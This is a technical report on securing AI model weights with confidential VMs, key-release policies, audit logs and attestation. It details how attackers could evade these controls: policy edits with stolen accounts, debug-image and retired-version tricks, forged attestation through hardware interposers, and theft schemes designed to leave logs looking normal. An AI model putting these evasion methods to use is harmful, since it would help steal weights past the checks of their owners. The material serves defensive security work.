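Several products let the developer keep the key away from the cloud provider altogether. Intel says customers of its verifier can run their own key service on their premises. It also publishes a sample that closely follows the exchange above. In the sample, a machine-learning model arrives as an encrypted file. The VM obtains a quote, gets a token from Intel, and presents the token to a separate key broker, which releases the key.

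The verifier determines whether such a policy can test the GPU. Intel's combined token includes claims about both the processor and the GPU, and the key manager can require both. The open-source broker Trustee receives evidence from both chips when a workload requests a secret such as a model's key, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. Fortanix, a key management vendor, says its product checks both reports and issues a single certificate before it releases a key. A developer would want to know how the product establishes that the two chips belong together.

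This route is harder on Azure because its H100 machines use AMD processors. In May 2025 Intel offered attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP on Azure only as a preview in its pilot environment. Anjuna sells a plugin that checks SEV-SNP reports for Vault, a widely used secrets manager. According to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, Azure signs an identity block for each VM, and the plugin can use a hash of Azure's public key to verify the VM. A policy based only on that key accepts anything Azure signs, so Azure still decides which firmware is acceptable unless the developer also checks the measurements.

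A product's response to failed attestation is also worth checking. Thales makes a key manager, CipherTrust, that can use Intel's verifier, and an agent that runs in the VM and guards the data. Thales' *Integrating with Intel® Tiber™ Trust Services and Intel TDX for Confidential Computing* states that the agent "does not prevent access to the encrypted data that it guards" after a failed attestation. If this means what it appears to mean, attestation in this product mainly warns of a problem rather than blocking access, and it wouldn't be suitable for model weights without some further control.

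### Three places to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations for the key service: the provider's service, the developer's server, and a service inside the TEE that runs the model. The table shows how each handles three problems.

| Location | Stolen administrator account | Dishonest provider | Broken key server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's key service | The thief edits the policy and decrypts | Can bypass the policy | The provider repairs it, but an intruder gains the provider's powers |
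| Developer's own server | A cloud account isn't enough; an account on the key server is | Has no access to the key if the server is elsewhere | An intruder may get every key; an outage stops new VMs from loading the model |
| Inside the TEE | No outside policy to edit | Must defeat the TEE | A restart can destroy the key |

The cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient option because it often supports attestation already. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how it fails if someone steals the developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, and edits the key's policy to allow decryption from another account the thief owns. The thief can then decrypt the weights without a TEE and without breaking the encryption or attestation.

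On Azure, a thief might not need to edit the policy. Under Microsoft's sample policy, an administrator who can grant the release right could give it to a confidential VM running the thief's own software, and that VM would pass the check. The sample reply also marks the policy as mutable. Making it immutable would presumably block later edits, but the developer would then need a new key each time the approved measurements changed. For frontier weights, that may be worth the inconvenience.

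A dishonest provider has even more ways to get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if another party controls the key service and only software policies protect it, there is no longer assurance that the provider can't read the weights. Microsoft's hardware security module makes the key harder to copy directly, but the vault would still release it if Microsoft's own verifier signed a false token.

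Moving the key to the developer's own server removes the provider's access to it and the cloud administrator's ability to edit the policy. But the server has administrators of its own, and someone who steals one of their accounts can edit its policy just as easily, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they say that the move "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". The benefit is that those accounts can be few, separate from the ones that run the model, and out of the provider's reach. The server also has to be outside the provider's cloud, because the provider could read the keys from the memory of an ordinary VM there.

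A developer that manages its own keys must protect them, secure a connection over the internet, and validate attestation correctly. If the developer gets the signature check wrong, an attacker can substitute a malicious image and still pass attestation. An external key manager takes over some of this work, but the developer must then trust another vendor.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key service only when a VM needs to decrypt the weights. A running VM already has its key, so disconnecting the service doesn't affect it. But a VM that crashes can't reload the model until the service is back online, so this approach suits a small, stable deployment better than one that grows and shrinks with demand.

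Putting the key service inside the TEE meets RAND's strictest condition, that the key never leaves. There is no external connection to attack. If the release rules are part of the measured software, nobody can change them without changing the measurement. An administrator can still shut the VM down, and some current TEEs have neither permanent storage nor a reproducible source of secret random numbers. On those TEEs, the key may exist only in encrypted memory, so the VM has to stay on. After a restart, the developer has to check the new VM's attestation and then encrypt the weights again for a new key, which is slow for several terabytes. Someone with a stolen developer account could also encrypt a copy for the wrong machine.

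For a developer that distrusts its cloud provider, running its own key server outside the provider's cloud seems the most practical choice at present. The developer then controls both the policy and the decision to release the key. It could also run the server in a TEE, which would help against an intruder on the machine but not against one who had stolen the credentials to edit the policy.

### Policies that release too much

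Most mistakes in a release policy are harmless because they make it too strict. For example, one of Microsoft's sample policies requires "sevsnpvm" in a field where the sample token has "azurevm". Key Vault would not release the key, the model wouldn't start, and someone would fix the policy the same day. If a policy is too loose, the approved VM still gets its key, so nobody notices that other VMs could get it too.

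**Debug images.** Google provides a debug version of Confidential Space that lets the operator log in to the VM. Pey and colleagues considered a setup in which Amazon's access-control system releases data to a container on Google Cloud, with Intel as the verifier. The container's author writes a policy that checks the container's hash but forgets to check for the STABLE attribute, which debug images lack. The operator then starts the approved container on a debug image. The hash matches because the container is genuine, and Intel issues a valid token. The operator logs in, copies the token and uses it to get the data.

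The reviewers found no existing control against this. Google's documentation describes the attribute, but they thought some readers might not appreciate its importance. Customers can fix the problem by adding one condition to the policy, but each has to know to add it. The finding came from the reviewers' threat model, and they didn't report that it had affected anyone. Overall, they found no major vulnerability in 34 person-days of work and rated nothing above low severity. An earlier review by NCC Group had already recommended that Google advise customers on configuring identity pools securely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the same warning about TEEs in general, that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside a TEE as well.

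During Google's preview period for Confidential Space, Intel's verifier checked the TDX evidence and then compared the firmware and VM image with Google's reference values (Intel, 2025). If the evidence was valid but the comparison failed, the verifier still issued a signed token, with "GCE" in the software-name field instead of "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE". A policy that checked only Intel's signature and the hardware type would have released the key to a VM with unknown firmware.

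Intel said it would stop issuing such tokens when the preview ended. Google's list of claims for tokens from its own verifier still allows both names, so it makes sense to keep checking the field.

Intel's general service also issues tokens by default to VMs that don't match the customer's policies. Since April 2024, a request can include an option, PolicyMustMatch, that withholds the token instead. This helps only if the key service makes the request itself. In the passport model the VM makes the request, and an attacker's VM would omit the option. A developer also can't rely on Intel's default policy, which Intel says "doesn't evaluate the trustworthiness of the attester".

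A developer that replaces flawed inference software may forget to remove the old version's hash from the release policy. An attacker can then start a copy of the old version, which can still receive the key, and exploit its flaw, even if that version is no longer in service anywhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

Google's STABLE attribute is meant to mark images that Google still supports, for about six months each. Google can withdraw the attribute early if it discovers a critical vulnerability, but it won't start removing it automatically from expired images until April 1, 2027. Until then, a policy that requires STABLE may accept images older than six months. The attribute applies only to Google's part of the VM, so the hash of the developer's own container stays valid until the developer deletes it from the policy.

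Developers can catch many of these errors by testing for refusals as well as successes. The tutorial tests an unapproved container. A fuller set of tests would also request the key from a debug image, from a retired version of the inference software, from a VM whose firmware doesn't match, and from one whose GPU is in debugging mode. If the key service releases the key to any of them, the policy is wrong. Developers need to repeat the tests after every policy edit. They also need to limit who can edit the policy, because anyone who can change it can in effect decrypt the weights.

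## What a key-release log records and what it misses

A developer may discover a theft months later, when the VMs involved no longer exist. The investigation then depends on what the key service recorded at the time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key service to decrypt weights, so that the developer can trace illicit uses, but they don't specify what an entry should contain.

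### A useful release record

A timestamp and an account name show that someone received a key. To show where the key went, the record has to let an outsider repeat the key service's decision:

| Field | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time of the request and of the release | Match the release to a planned start |
| Key version and a hash of the encrypted weights | Identify the model that the key opens |
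| The processor's signed evidence and the boot event log | Recheck the software, including firmware versions that later turn out to have flaws |
| The GPU's signed report | Recheck the GPU's firmware and its confidential mode |
| Identifiers of the processor and each GPU | Look for machines outside the fleet |
| The nonce and the VM's public key | Confirm that the evidence answered this request, and which VM could open the reply |
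| Hash of the release policy in force | Find releases made while the policy was too loose |
| The verifier's token and the decision, including refusals | Compare the verdict with the evidence and notice failed attempts |

The chip identifiers should come from the signed evidence, because a requester can put anything in an unsigned field. The record also has to remain checkable after certificates expire, so the key service should store the chip makers' certificates and revocation lists with the evidence. Old tokens can be hard to check for the same reason, but Google Cloud offers a type that carries its signer's certificate chain in the header, so a developer should be able to check one years later without looking up Google's old keys.

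*SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, notes that Microsoft's firmware layer on Azure requests the hardware report once, when the VM loads, and caches it in the virtual TPM. An Azure record must therefore also include the virtual TPM's quote, which contains the nonce.

Raw evidence takes up space and reveals which chips and software the developer uses. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a design for recording the actions of AI agents, deals with both problems by keeping only hashes and basic metadata in the log and storing the encrypted contents elsewhere. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) derives a key $K_t$ for each period $t$ from a master secret, and from that a key for each event $i$:

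$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

HKDF is a standard key-derivation function that nobody can feasibly reverse, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. A developer could use the same method to show a regulator one key release without disclosing its whole fleet.

### What Azure and Google keep

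Azure Key Vault saves no audit log until the customer enables logging and provides a storage account. Entries appear within ten minutes of the operation, according to Microsoft. A customer who never enabled logging will find it hard to confirm whether anyone accessed a key, and Microsoft warns that the vault's contents may have to be treated as compromised.

Microsoft's *AZKVAuditLogs* lists columns that include the time, the key's ID, the caller's account and IP address, and the result. It lists none for attestation evidence, chip identifiers, the nonce or the version of the release policy. The contents of the "Properties" column vary by operation, so a developer should make a test release to see what appears there. Microsoft's description of that column mentions the client software, the address of the request and the status code. If only those details appear, an investigator could tell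 which account received the key, but not which chip received it or what software was running.

Google splits the information between services, because Cloud KMS receives only the access token that the identity pool issued in exchange for the attestation token. *Who Touched My GCP Project*, a guide by the security company Mitiga, shows that the log entry for such an exchange contains both the outside identity and the internal one that Google maps it to. The guide's example uses an Amazon identity, but the entry for an attestation token should look similar. An investigator then has to match that entry to the later decryption.

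Google Cloud doesn't log decryption by default. *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* lists decrypt calls under the Data Access logs, which are off unless the customer enables them, according to *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Changes to who may use the key go in the Admin Activity logs, which nobody can turn off. So if a thief gives an account permission to decrypt and then uses that account to decrypt the weights, a developer who keeps the default settings will have a record only of the permission change.

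The log may also omit the caller's IP address. Google Cloud records "gce-internal-ip" instead if the caller is a VM that has no external address and belongs to a different organisation from the key. This could easily apply to a partner running the developer's model in its own organisation.

| | Azure Key Vault | Google Cloud KMS |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the key | Logged if the customer enables logging | Logged if the customer enables Data Access logs |
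| Changes to access | In the same optional log | Always logged |
| Attestation evidence | No dedicated column | Handled by a separate service |
| Who could delete entries or stop logging | The customer's administrators | The customer's administrators, for Data Access logs |
| Who could leave an entry out from the start | Microsoft | Google |

Anyone who steals the developer's administrator account gets the powers in the fourth row. Sending copies of the log entries to an account with different administrators limits the damage. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* describes how to route entries elsewhere automatically and keep them for 1 to 3,650 days. Copying doesn't help with the last row, because the provider creates the entries. The threat model in Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* leaves out attacks on Google Cloud itself.

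Some key managers' logs let an investigator trace each released key to the attestation behind it. Anjuna's *Audit logging* describes four log entries for every attestation: a request and a response for the challenge, and another pair for the answer. The two responses share an ID. If attestation succeeds, the VM receives a token with an identifier unique to that run, and the identifier appears again whenever the VM reads a secret.

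Even this log needs some configuration. By default it stores hashes of the shared ID and the software's identifiers instead of readable values. The customer can also choose to keep the raw evidence readable, but Anjuna warns that it may be too large for the log. Entries for failed attestations contain no measurements, so a developer who discards the raw evidence can see that a machine was refused but not what it was running.

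A developer that runs its own key service can record every field in the first table, and the provider can't remove any of them. Anyone else who relies on the log, such as a regulator or an insurer, then has to trust the developer instead of the provider.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A hash chain lets outsiders check a log without trusting whoever keeps it. The log's keeper hashes each entry $e_i$ together with the previous hash:

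$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

*SecLaaS* (2013), a design for making cloud logs usable in forensic investigations, chains its entries this way and has the provider generate a proof of the log at the end of each day.

Suppose the log has 500 entries on Monday night and the keeper sends $h_{500}$ to an auditor. On Tuesday someone rewrites entry 212. That changes $h_{212}$ and every hash after it, so when the auditor recomputes the chain, the recomputed $h_{500}$ no longer matches Monday's value. If the keeper controlled the only copy of $h_{500}$, it could rewrite entry 212, recompute the rest of the chain, and present a log that looked intact. The keeper can still change entries added since it last sent out a hash without being detected, so it should send hashes often.

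To check a single entry in a chain, the auditor has to recompute all the later hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, until one root hash remains. A service that releases 500 keys a day writes 182,500 entries a year. That is fewer than $2^{18} = 262{,}144$, so the log's keeper can prove that any one of them is in the tree by supplying 18 hashes.

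A dishonest keeper could also maintain two logs and show one to the developer and the other to the auditor. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes the usual defence, in which independent "witnesses" check that no earlier entry has been changed or removed, then countersign the log's latest state. If the developer and the auditor both require signatures from the same witnesses, the keeper can't give them different versions unless the witnesses cooperate or someone steals their signing keys.

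The same post describes a prototype that could be adapted for key releases. A witness's signing key is in Google's KMS, and an automated job on GitHub fetches the audit logs and access settings from Google and publishes them in a public repository. The witness's operator never handles the logs, so it can't edit them on the way. A developer could use this arrangement to convince a regulator that it hadn't tampered with its logs, though the regulator would still be relying on Google to have written them honestly. *VAMS* (2018), a system for auditing access to confidential data, follows the principle that log servers should not depend solely on the party that the evidence concerns.

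Hash chains, trees and witnesses protect only entries that were written to the log. If the key service releases a key without logging it, the chain is still consistent.

Transparent decryption partly closes this gap. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyses a version in which several trustees each hold a share of the decryption key. Before using its share, a trustee checks proofs that the request is in the log and that nobody has removed anything from the log since the trustee last checked. The developer and an outside auditor could each hold a share of the key that unwraps the weights key, so that neither could secretly release the weights key without the other's help.

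### Sound logs and complete logs

A log is *sound* if each entry reports a real release to the environment it names. It is *complete* if every decryption has an entry. A developer needs both properties to know where its weights have been readable, but key release supports soundness much better than completeness.

Each entry contains evidence of its own soundness, because a chip signed the measurements, the nonce and the public key that encrypted the reply. A false entry would pass a recheck only if someone forged that signature or the reference values used to check it, or controlled the service that writes the log. Transparent decryption makes the log somewhat more complete, but only for requests that reach the trustees.

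Completeness is harder because the VM typically attests and asks for the key only once, at startup. After that, neither the VM nor anyone who copies the key or the weights out of it needs to contact the key service again.

The environment can also change after the key arrives. *PS-UIE* (2026) points out that software in a confidential VM may later load kernel modules, start new services and run new code, none of which is covered by evidence from launch. The release record remains an accurate description of the VM only at the moment of release.

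A key-release log is more complete when each use of the data requires the key server, as in *Keypad*, a file system for theft-prone mobile devices. *Keypad* encrypts files on the device and keeps the keys on a remote audit server, which must take part each time someone opens a protected file. After a theft, the owner can see which files the thief opened and tell the server to refuse any more keys. This works because a thief has to open many small files one at a time. A language model needs all its weights and keeps them loaded for as long as it runs, so its log has a single entry for the whole run instead of the thousands that *Keypad* would record.

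### A fleet of 500 servers

An example with invented numbers shows what a developer can catch by comparing the log with its deployment schedule. The developer has 500 servers, and each restarts once a day in a planned ten-minute window. For each server, the schedule lists the chip identifiers, the restart window and the model version to load. Crashes cause four more restarts on an average day, and each crash produces a report. An average day therefore has 504 key releases, and the developer matches 500 to the schedule and four to crash reports.

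A thief with a stolen administrator account could start the approved software on a genuine confidential machine in a laboratory, planning to attack the hardware there. The machine would pass attestation and get the key. The developer could detect this by comparing the key-release log with its other records, because the machine's chip identifiers aren't in the fleet and the release matches neither a scheduled window nor a crash. But if the release happens at 03:12 and the developer compares the records at midnight, the thief has had almost 21 hours to attack the hardware. Putting the schedule into the release policy would be better, because the key service would then refuse the request, but the schedule would need as much protection as the rest of the policy.

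A thief inside the provider who can forge attestation evidence could block server 217's request during its planned window and send a forged request with the same chip identifiers and the thief's own public key. The key service would then encrypt the key to the thief's public key and record a normal release to server 217.

The real server 217 still has no key. If the thief lets it request one again, the log has 505 entries, and the extra one looks like a restart after a crash. The developer would notice only by checking whether server 217 had crashed. A more careful thief could leave the server without a key, load the stolen weights on an unprotected machine, and answer users' requests from there. The releases, the schedule and the number of working servers would then all match.

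If someone with physical access to server 300 reads the weights out of its GPU memory, the log won't record the theft, because the thief doesn't request a key. It will contain only its usual 504 entries, all of them accurate.

| Event | Releases that day | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 504 | Everything matches |
| Unscheduled release | 505 | One release to an unknown machine |
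| Forged release, and the real server asks again | 505 | One release that resembles a crash restart |
| Forged release, and the thief replaces the server | 504 | Everything matches |
| Theft from memory | 504 | Everything matches |

The log is unsound for server 217 because an entry names an environment that never received the key. For server 300 it is sound but incomplete. If the weights later turn up for sale, the developer can use the log to confirm that 500 machines had that version, but not to single out server 300, since every server had identical weights.

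### What a clean log is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone looks at the log, that someone stole the weights during the period it covers. Let $q$ be the chance that a theft leaves a trace the developer would recognise, and assume there are no false alarms. The log is clean if there was no theft, with probability $1-p$, or if there was one that left no trace, with probability $p(1-q)$. These add up to $1-pq$, so by Bayes' rule:

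$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{clean log}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Of 1,000 hypothetical developers with $p = 5\%$, 50 have had their weights stolen. If $q = 40\%$, 20 of the thefts appear in the logs. The other 980 developers have clean logs, but 30 of them, or about 3.1%, have had their weights stolen. If $q = 90\%$, 955 developers have clean logs, and five of them, or about 0.5%, have had their weights stolen. A clean log reduces the probability of theft by a little over a third in the first case and by about nine tenths in the second. If logging was off, $q$ is zero, and the empty log leaves the probability at 5%.

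No one has measured $q$ for model weights, as far as the published sources show, but it has a ceiling. It can't exceed the share of thefts that involve a request to the key service. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of thefts would use an unscheduled request, 20% forged evidence and 40% no request at all. If the developer catches 90% of the unscheduled requests and 20% of the forgeries, then

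$$q = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 40\%.$$

Catching every unscheduled request and every forgery would raise $q$ to only 60%, and the probability of theft after a clean log would still be about 2.1%. $q$ could reach 90% only if at least nine in ten thefts went through the key service.

A thief who knows about the log will prefer a method that leaves no entry, which lowers $q$. The log may still be useful, because copying a GPU's memory is harder than using a stolen password, and some thieves will give up. This lowers $p$, but the developer can't measure that from the log.

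The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. With four crashes a day, nobody will be able to fully explain every restart. A developer that gets used to accepting unexplained restarts without investigating will also accept the second request from server 217, so $q$ should count only the thefts that the developer would recognise as thefts.

### Repeated attestation

A VM can attest again while it is running. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network whose VMs attest again about every 72 minutes, or 20 times a day, and include the GPU's attestation output. In the invented fleet, this schedule would add 10,000 entries a day. The paper's network also requires all requests for a VM after its first boot to come from the same IP address.

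A key-release log is mainly useful for dating events. A release record shows when the weights became readable, and a series of successful checks shows that the same environment was still running hours or days later. If server 217 stops responding, the developer knows to within 72 minutes when it lost contact. Repeated checks can also show that a GPU has left confidential mode.

Repeated attestation checks can miss changes in the VM's software. The launch measurement is fixed when the VM starts, so a later report contains the same value even if someone has since broken in. To detect new programs, the VM has to measure them as they load, and *PS-UIE* proposes doing this from a more privileged layer inside the VM. On Azure, the hardware report is cached and provides no new evidence when a check is repeated, so each repeat check depends on the virtual TPM. If a thief copies the weights without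 changing the measured software, the VM will still pass the next check.

### Changing and dividing the keys

Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key is useful. The developer can encrypt the weights under a new data encryption key every week and delete the old file. Someone who steals last week's key then has nothing to decrypt with it unless they also kept a copy of last week's file, in which case they can decrypt the weights at any time. Changing only the wrapping key takes much less computation, since the developer doesn't have to re-encrypt terabytes of weights, but the data encryption key stays the same, so a leaked copy of it still works.

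The developer could also have its software erase the weights unless it receives new permission every few hours. Each renewal would produce a log entry, and the developer could shut down a server by refusing to renew its permission. However, only the approved software would enforce this rule, so a copy of the weights outside the VM would still work.

If each server has its own data encryption key and its own encrypted copy of the weights, a stolen key can be traced. If server 300's key turns up elsewhere, the developer knows which machine to investigate, and the key decrypts only that server's copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give another reason to divide the keys, which is that weights are too large for some encryption methods to encrypt safely under one key.

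The main drawback of encrypting a separate copy of the weights for each server is storage. If the encrypted weights take up two terabytes, copies for 500 servers take up a petabyte. The developer could save space by storing one encrypted file and wrapping its key separately for each server, but then all 500 servers would get the same data encryption key, and if it leaked, the developer couldn't tell which server it came from. Separate keys don't help trace stolen decrypted weights, because those are identical on every server.

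### Keeping the key service offline

A key service can't release a key at 03:12 if it is offline then. If the developer schedules all 500 restarts within one hour of the day and disconnects the service for the other 23, the thief with the laboratory machine has to make the request during that hour, when staff can watch the log as it grows. Any sign that the service was used outside that hour is itself a reason for alarm.

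With four crashes a day, fewer than 1% of the servers would be waiting for the key service to reconnect at any time, which many developers could accept for a particularly dangerous model. A fault that restarted the whole fleet would be more serious, because someone would have to bring the service online in a hurry and approve 500 unscheduled releases. A thief who waited for such a fault, or caused one, could more easily hide an extra request among them.

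## Attacks that forge the evidence or bypass it

Two thefts in the invented fleet left the log looking normal, because forged evidence produced an ordinary release record for server 217 and the theft from server 300's memory produced no entry. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on real processors, though what they took was less valuable than a frontier model. Some attacks require a few minutes of physical access to the opened server, while others require only control of the host software, which a cloud provider has on every machine it owns.

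An investigator may later find that a forged entry names a chip whose certificate the manufacturer has revoked, but a theft from memory leaves no record to check.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik LLC, announced the TEE.fail attack in October 2025 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had priced such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 because they bought it second-hand.

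Encrypted data ought to be useless to an onlooker, but server processors encrypt memory deterministically:

$$c = \mathrm{Enc}(k, a, d)$$

Here $k$ is the processor's key, $a$ is the memory address, $d$ is the data and $c$ is the ciphertext. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An attacker who can read the ciphertext can therefore see when a value repeats, and repeats during a calculation can reveal a secret. Intel's older design for PCs didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to reach 1 TB on servers.

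The researchers used this weakness to recover an Intel signing key called the Provisioning Certification Key. It belongs to the Intel enclave that certifies the Quoting Enclave's key, so anyone who has it can certify their own signing key and sign quotes with any contents. The machine they took it from was fully patched and had Intel's top rating, "UpToDate". According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers also forged a quote with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at the same rating.

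Against a key service, a thief with the stolen key would take the service's nonce $n$, generate a public key $pk'$, and sign a quote containing the approved measurement $m$:

$$Q = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{stolen}}\bigl(m,\ H(n \,\|\, pk')\bigr)$$

The signature verifies against Intel's certificates, the nonce is fresh, and the measurement is on the approved list, so the key service encrypts the weights key with $pk'$ and records a normal release.

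Forged evidence is harder to detect than a false token from the provider's verifier, because an independent verifier that rechecks the evidence will reach the same wrong result as the provider's.

The researchers also got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking a GPU, by presenting a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own. This worked because the GPU's signature doesn't identify the VM it serves. They tried it on two applications built with Phala Network's dstack toolkit, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. Including a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's quote wouldn't have prevented this, because someone who can forge the quote can put any hash in it.

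Chuang and colleagues showed that the same equipment can also be used to bypass the record. Without forging anything, they took a private key directly out of an enclave belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain worth about $57 million, and used it to obtain the network's master key. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they recovered a signing key from a program running inside a confidential VM, even though the processor had a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the host. A weights key in a VM's memory is a similar target, but how easily a thief could recover it would depend on how the inference software uses it. The GPU's own memory isn't on the bus that the researchers tapped.

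The attack on AMD did not recover AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them. On AMD systems, the Secure Processor does the signing.

This complicates the comparison between Google and Azure. Google's confidential H100 machine has a 4th Gen Intel Xeon, which Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists as affected, along with the 5th Gen Xeon and the Xeon 6. The machine's measurements depend less on the provider's software than Azure's do, but a provider with an interposer could forge all of them. On Azure's AMD machines, the published attack would steal secrets from a running VM rather than impersonate one.

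### WireTap and Battering RAM

Four weeks before TEE.fail, researchers from the same two universities announced WireTap, an attack on SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. The attack, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, used similar equipment at a similar cost to recover an attestation key from a server with DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 memory that TEE.fail targets.

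WireTap produced the closest published parallel to a fraudulent key release, though it doesn't break confidential VMs directly. Secret Network's nodes share a secret and give it only to new nodes that pass attestation. The researchers joined the project's test network with a forged attestation and received that secret, which would have been the theft at server 217 if the secret had been a weights key.

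Customers check Microsoft's attestation verifier by examining an SGX quote. Someone with a stolen SGX attestation key could forge that quote, so the check gives little protection against a dishonest Microsoft.

Battering RAM costs even less, with hardware priced at under 50 euros according to KU Leuven, where several of its inventors work. The university says an attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device behaves normally at first, and the attacker later switches it to redirect protected memory addresses, which lets them corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. A machine can therefore pass its startup checks and produce an accurate attestation before the attack begins. Battering RAM also gets around the software defences that Intel and AMD added in response to BadRAM, the same team's earlier attack.

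| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | Not given | About 15 minutes |
| Hardware | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| What the researchers obtained | Attestation key | Secrets from protected memory | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing key on AMD |
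| Main effect on a release record | False entry that looks normal | No entry for the theft | Either |
| Fixed? | No | No | No |

The times come from the Ritual employee's post. Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The two figures may cover different steps, but either would be short enough for the attack to be carried out during an ordinary maintenance visit.

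### Attacks through the provider's own software

SEV-SNP and TDX are supposed to protect a VM even if the host software is hostile, so an attack from the host software is a failure by the vendor's own standard. For a provider, it is also cheaper and less noticeable than a physical attack because it doesn't require equipment or sending anyone to the machine.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, acted as a dishonest provider with an AMD Zen 5 server. They controlled the hypervisor and startup firmware, both of which AMD treats as untrusted, and misconfigured the connections inside the processor. This gave them control of the table that SEV-SNP uses to decide who may write to each page of memory.

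They first started a modified VM and had AMD's Secure Processor sign a report containing the approved VM's measurement. This worked every time. The chip was genuine, its key was still secret and its identifier was correct, so a developer comparing the release record with a list of its own machines would find nothing wrong.

In another experiment, they let an unmodified VM pass attestation and then switched on debug mode, which lets the host read and write the VM's memory. The switch took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials, and the VM could not detect it. A release record would show debug mode as off because it was off when the key service checked.

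AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025. It released firmware fixes for its main server chips between November 26 and December 15, and published the bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) in April. The bulletin lists the lowest firmware version a verifier should accept on each processor series, such as 0x5 for the EPYC 9005 and 0x1C for the 9004. AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality. That rating seems too low for a developer guarding weights, because Schlüter and colleagues could read any memory in the VM.

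They chose AMD partly because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented, so they couldn't do the equivalent analysis there. The fact that fewer such attacks are known for Intel's TDX is therefore only weak evidence that TDX is safer, and Google's review found a flaw that let the host take over a TDX machine.

Two related AMD attacks became public at around the same time. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server manufacturer Thomas-Krenn, covers an October 2025 flaw that let a host administrator write to the same memory table while SEV-SNP was starting. The flaw affected three generations of processors, and AMD issued firmware updates. The attack in *BreakFAST* (2026) made the Secure Processor carry out privileged changes for the attacker, which again allowed false attestation and debug access.

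### A stolen root secret

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a machine running old firmware can't pretend to be up to date. Each chip has a secret root seed, and each firmware version gets a seed that the chip derives by repeated hashing. In simplified form:

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v), \qquad s_{255} = \text{root seed}$$

The chip signs its reports with a key derived from the seed for its current firmware version. Someone who breaks into version 3 and steals $s_3$ can compute $s_2$ and $s_1$, but can't reverse the hash to get $s_4$. If AMD fixes the flaw in version 4 and the key service requires version 4, the stolen seed is useless.

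This defence depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it using only software from an EPYC 7413, one of the Milan processors that introduced SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which a provider has. With the root seed, they could forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released, so raising the minimum version no longer keeps the attacker out.

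AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier one that exploits an already disclosed vulnerability. But Shen and Qin report that the earlier attack remains possible on Milan, because nobody can change the chip's built-in startup code and an attacker can always reinstall the old firmware. Signing reports with a cloud provider's key (the VLEK) doesn't help either, since the chip's own key protects the provider's key on its way to the chip.

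Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on the Milan generation. A developer can avoid it by refusing to release keys to any Milan processor, no matter how recent its reported firmware is.

### Theft from a VM that attested honestly

CacheWarp, published in 2023, was an early sign that SEV-SNP could fail at runtime. A faulty processor instruction let a hostile host revert parts of a VM's memory to an earlier state and corrupt what the VM did next. StackWarp, announced in January 2026 by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, also corrupts a running VM and, according to The Hacker News, affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could include rogue employees of a cloud provider and could steal secrets such as keys and passwords.

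AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp as low or medium severity, depending on the scoring system's version, and says that fixes are available. The score is lower because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. That makes sense for most server buyers, but a provider already has those rights.

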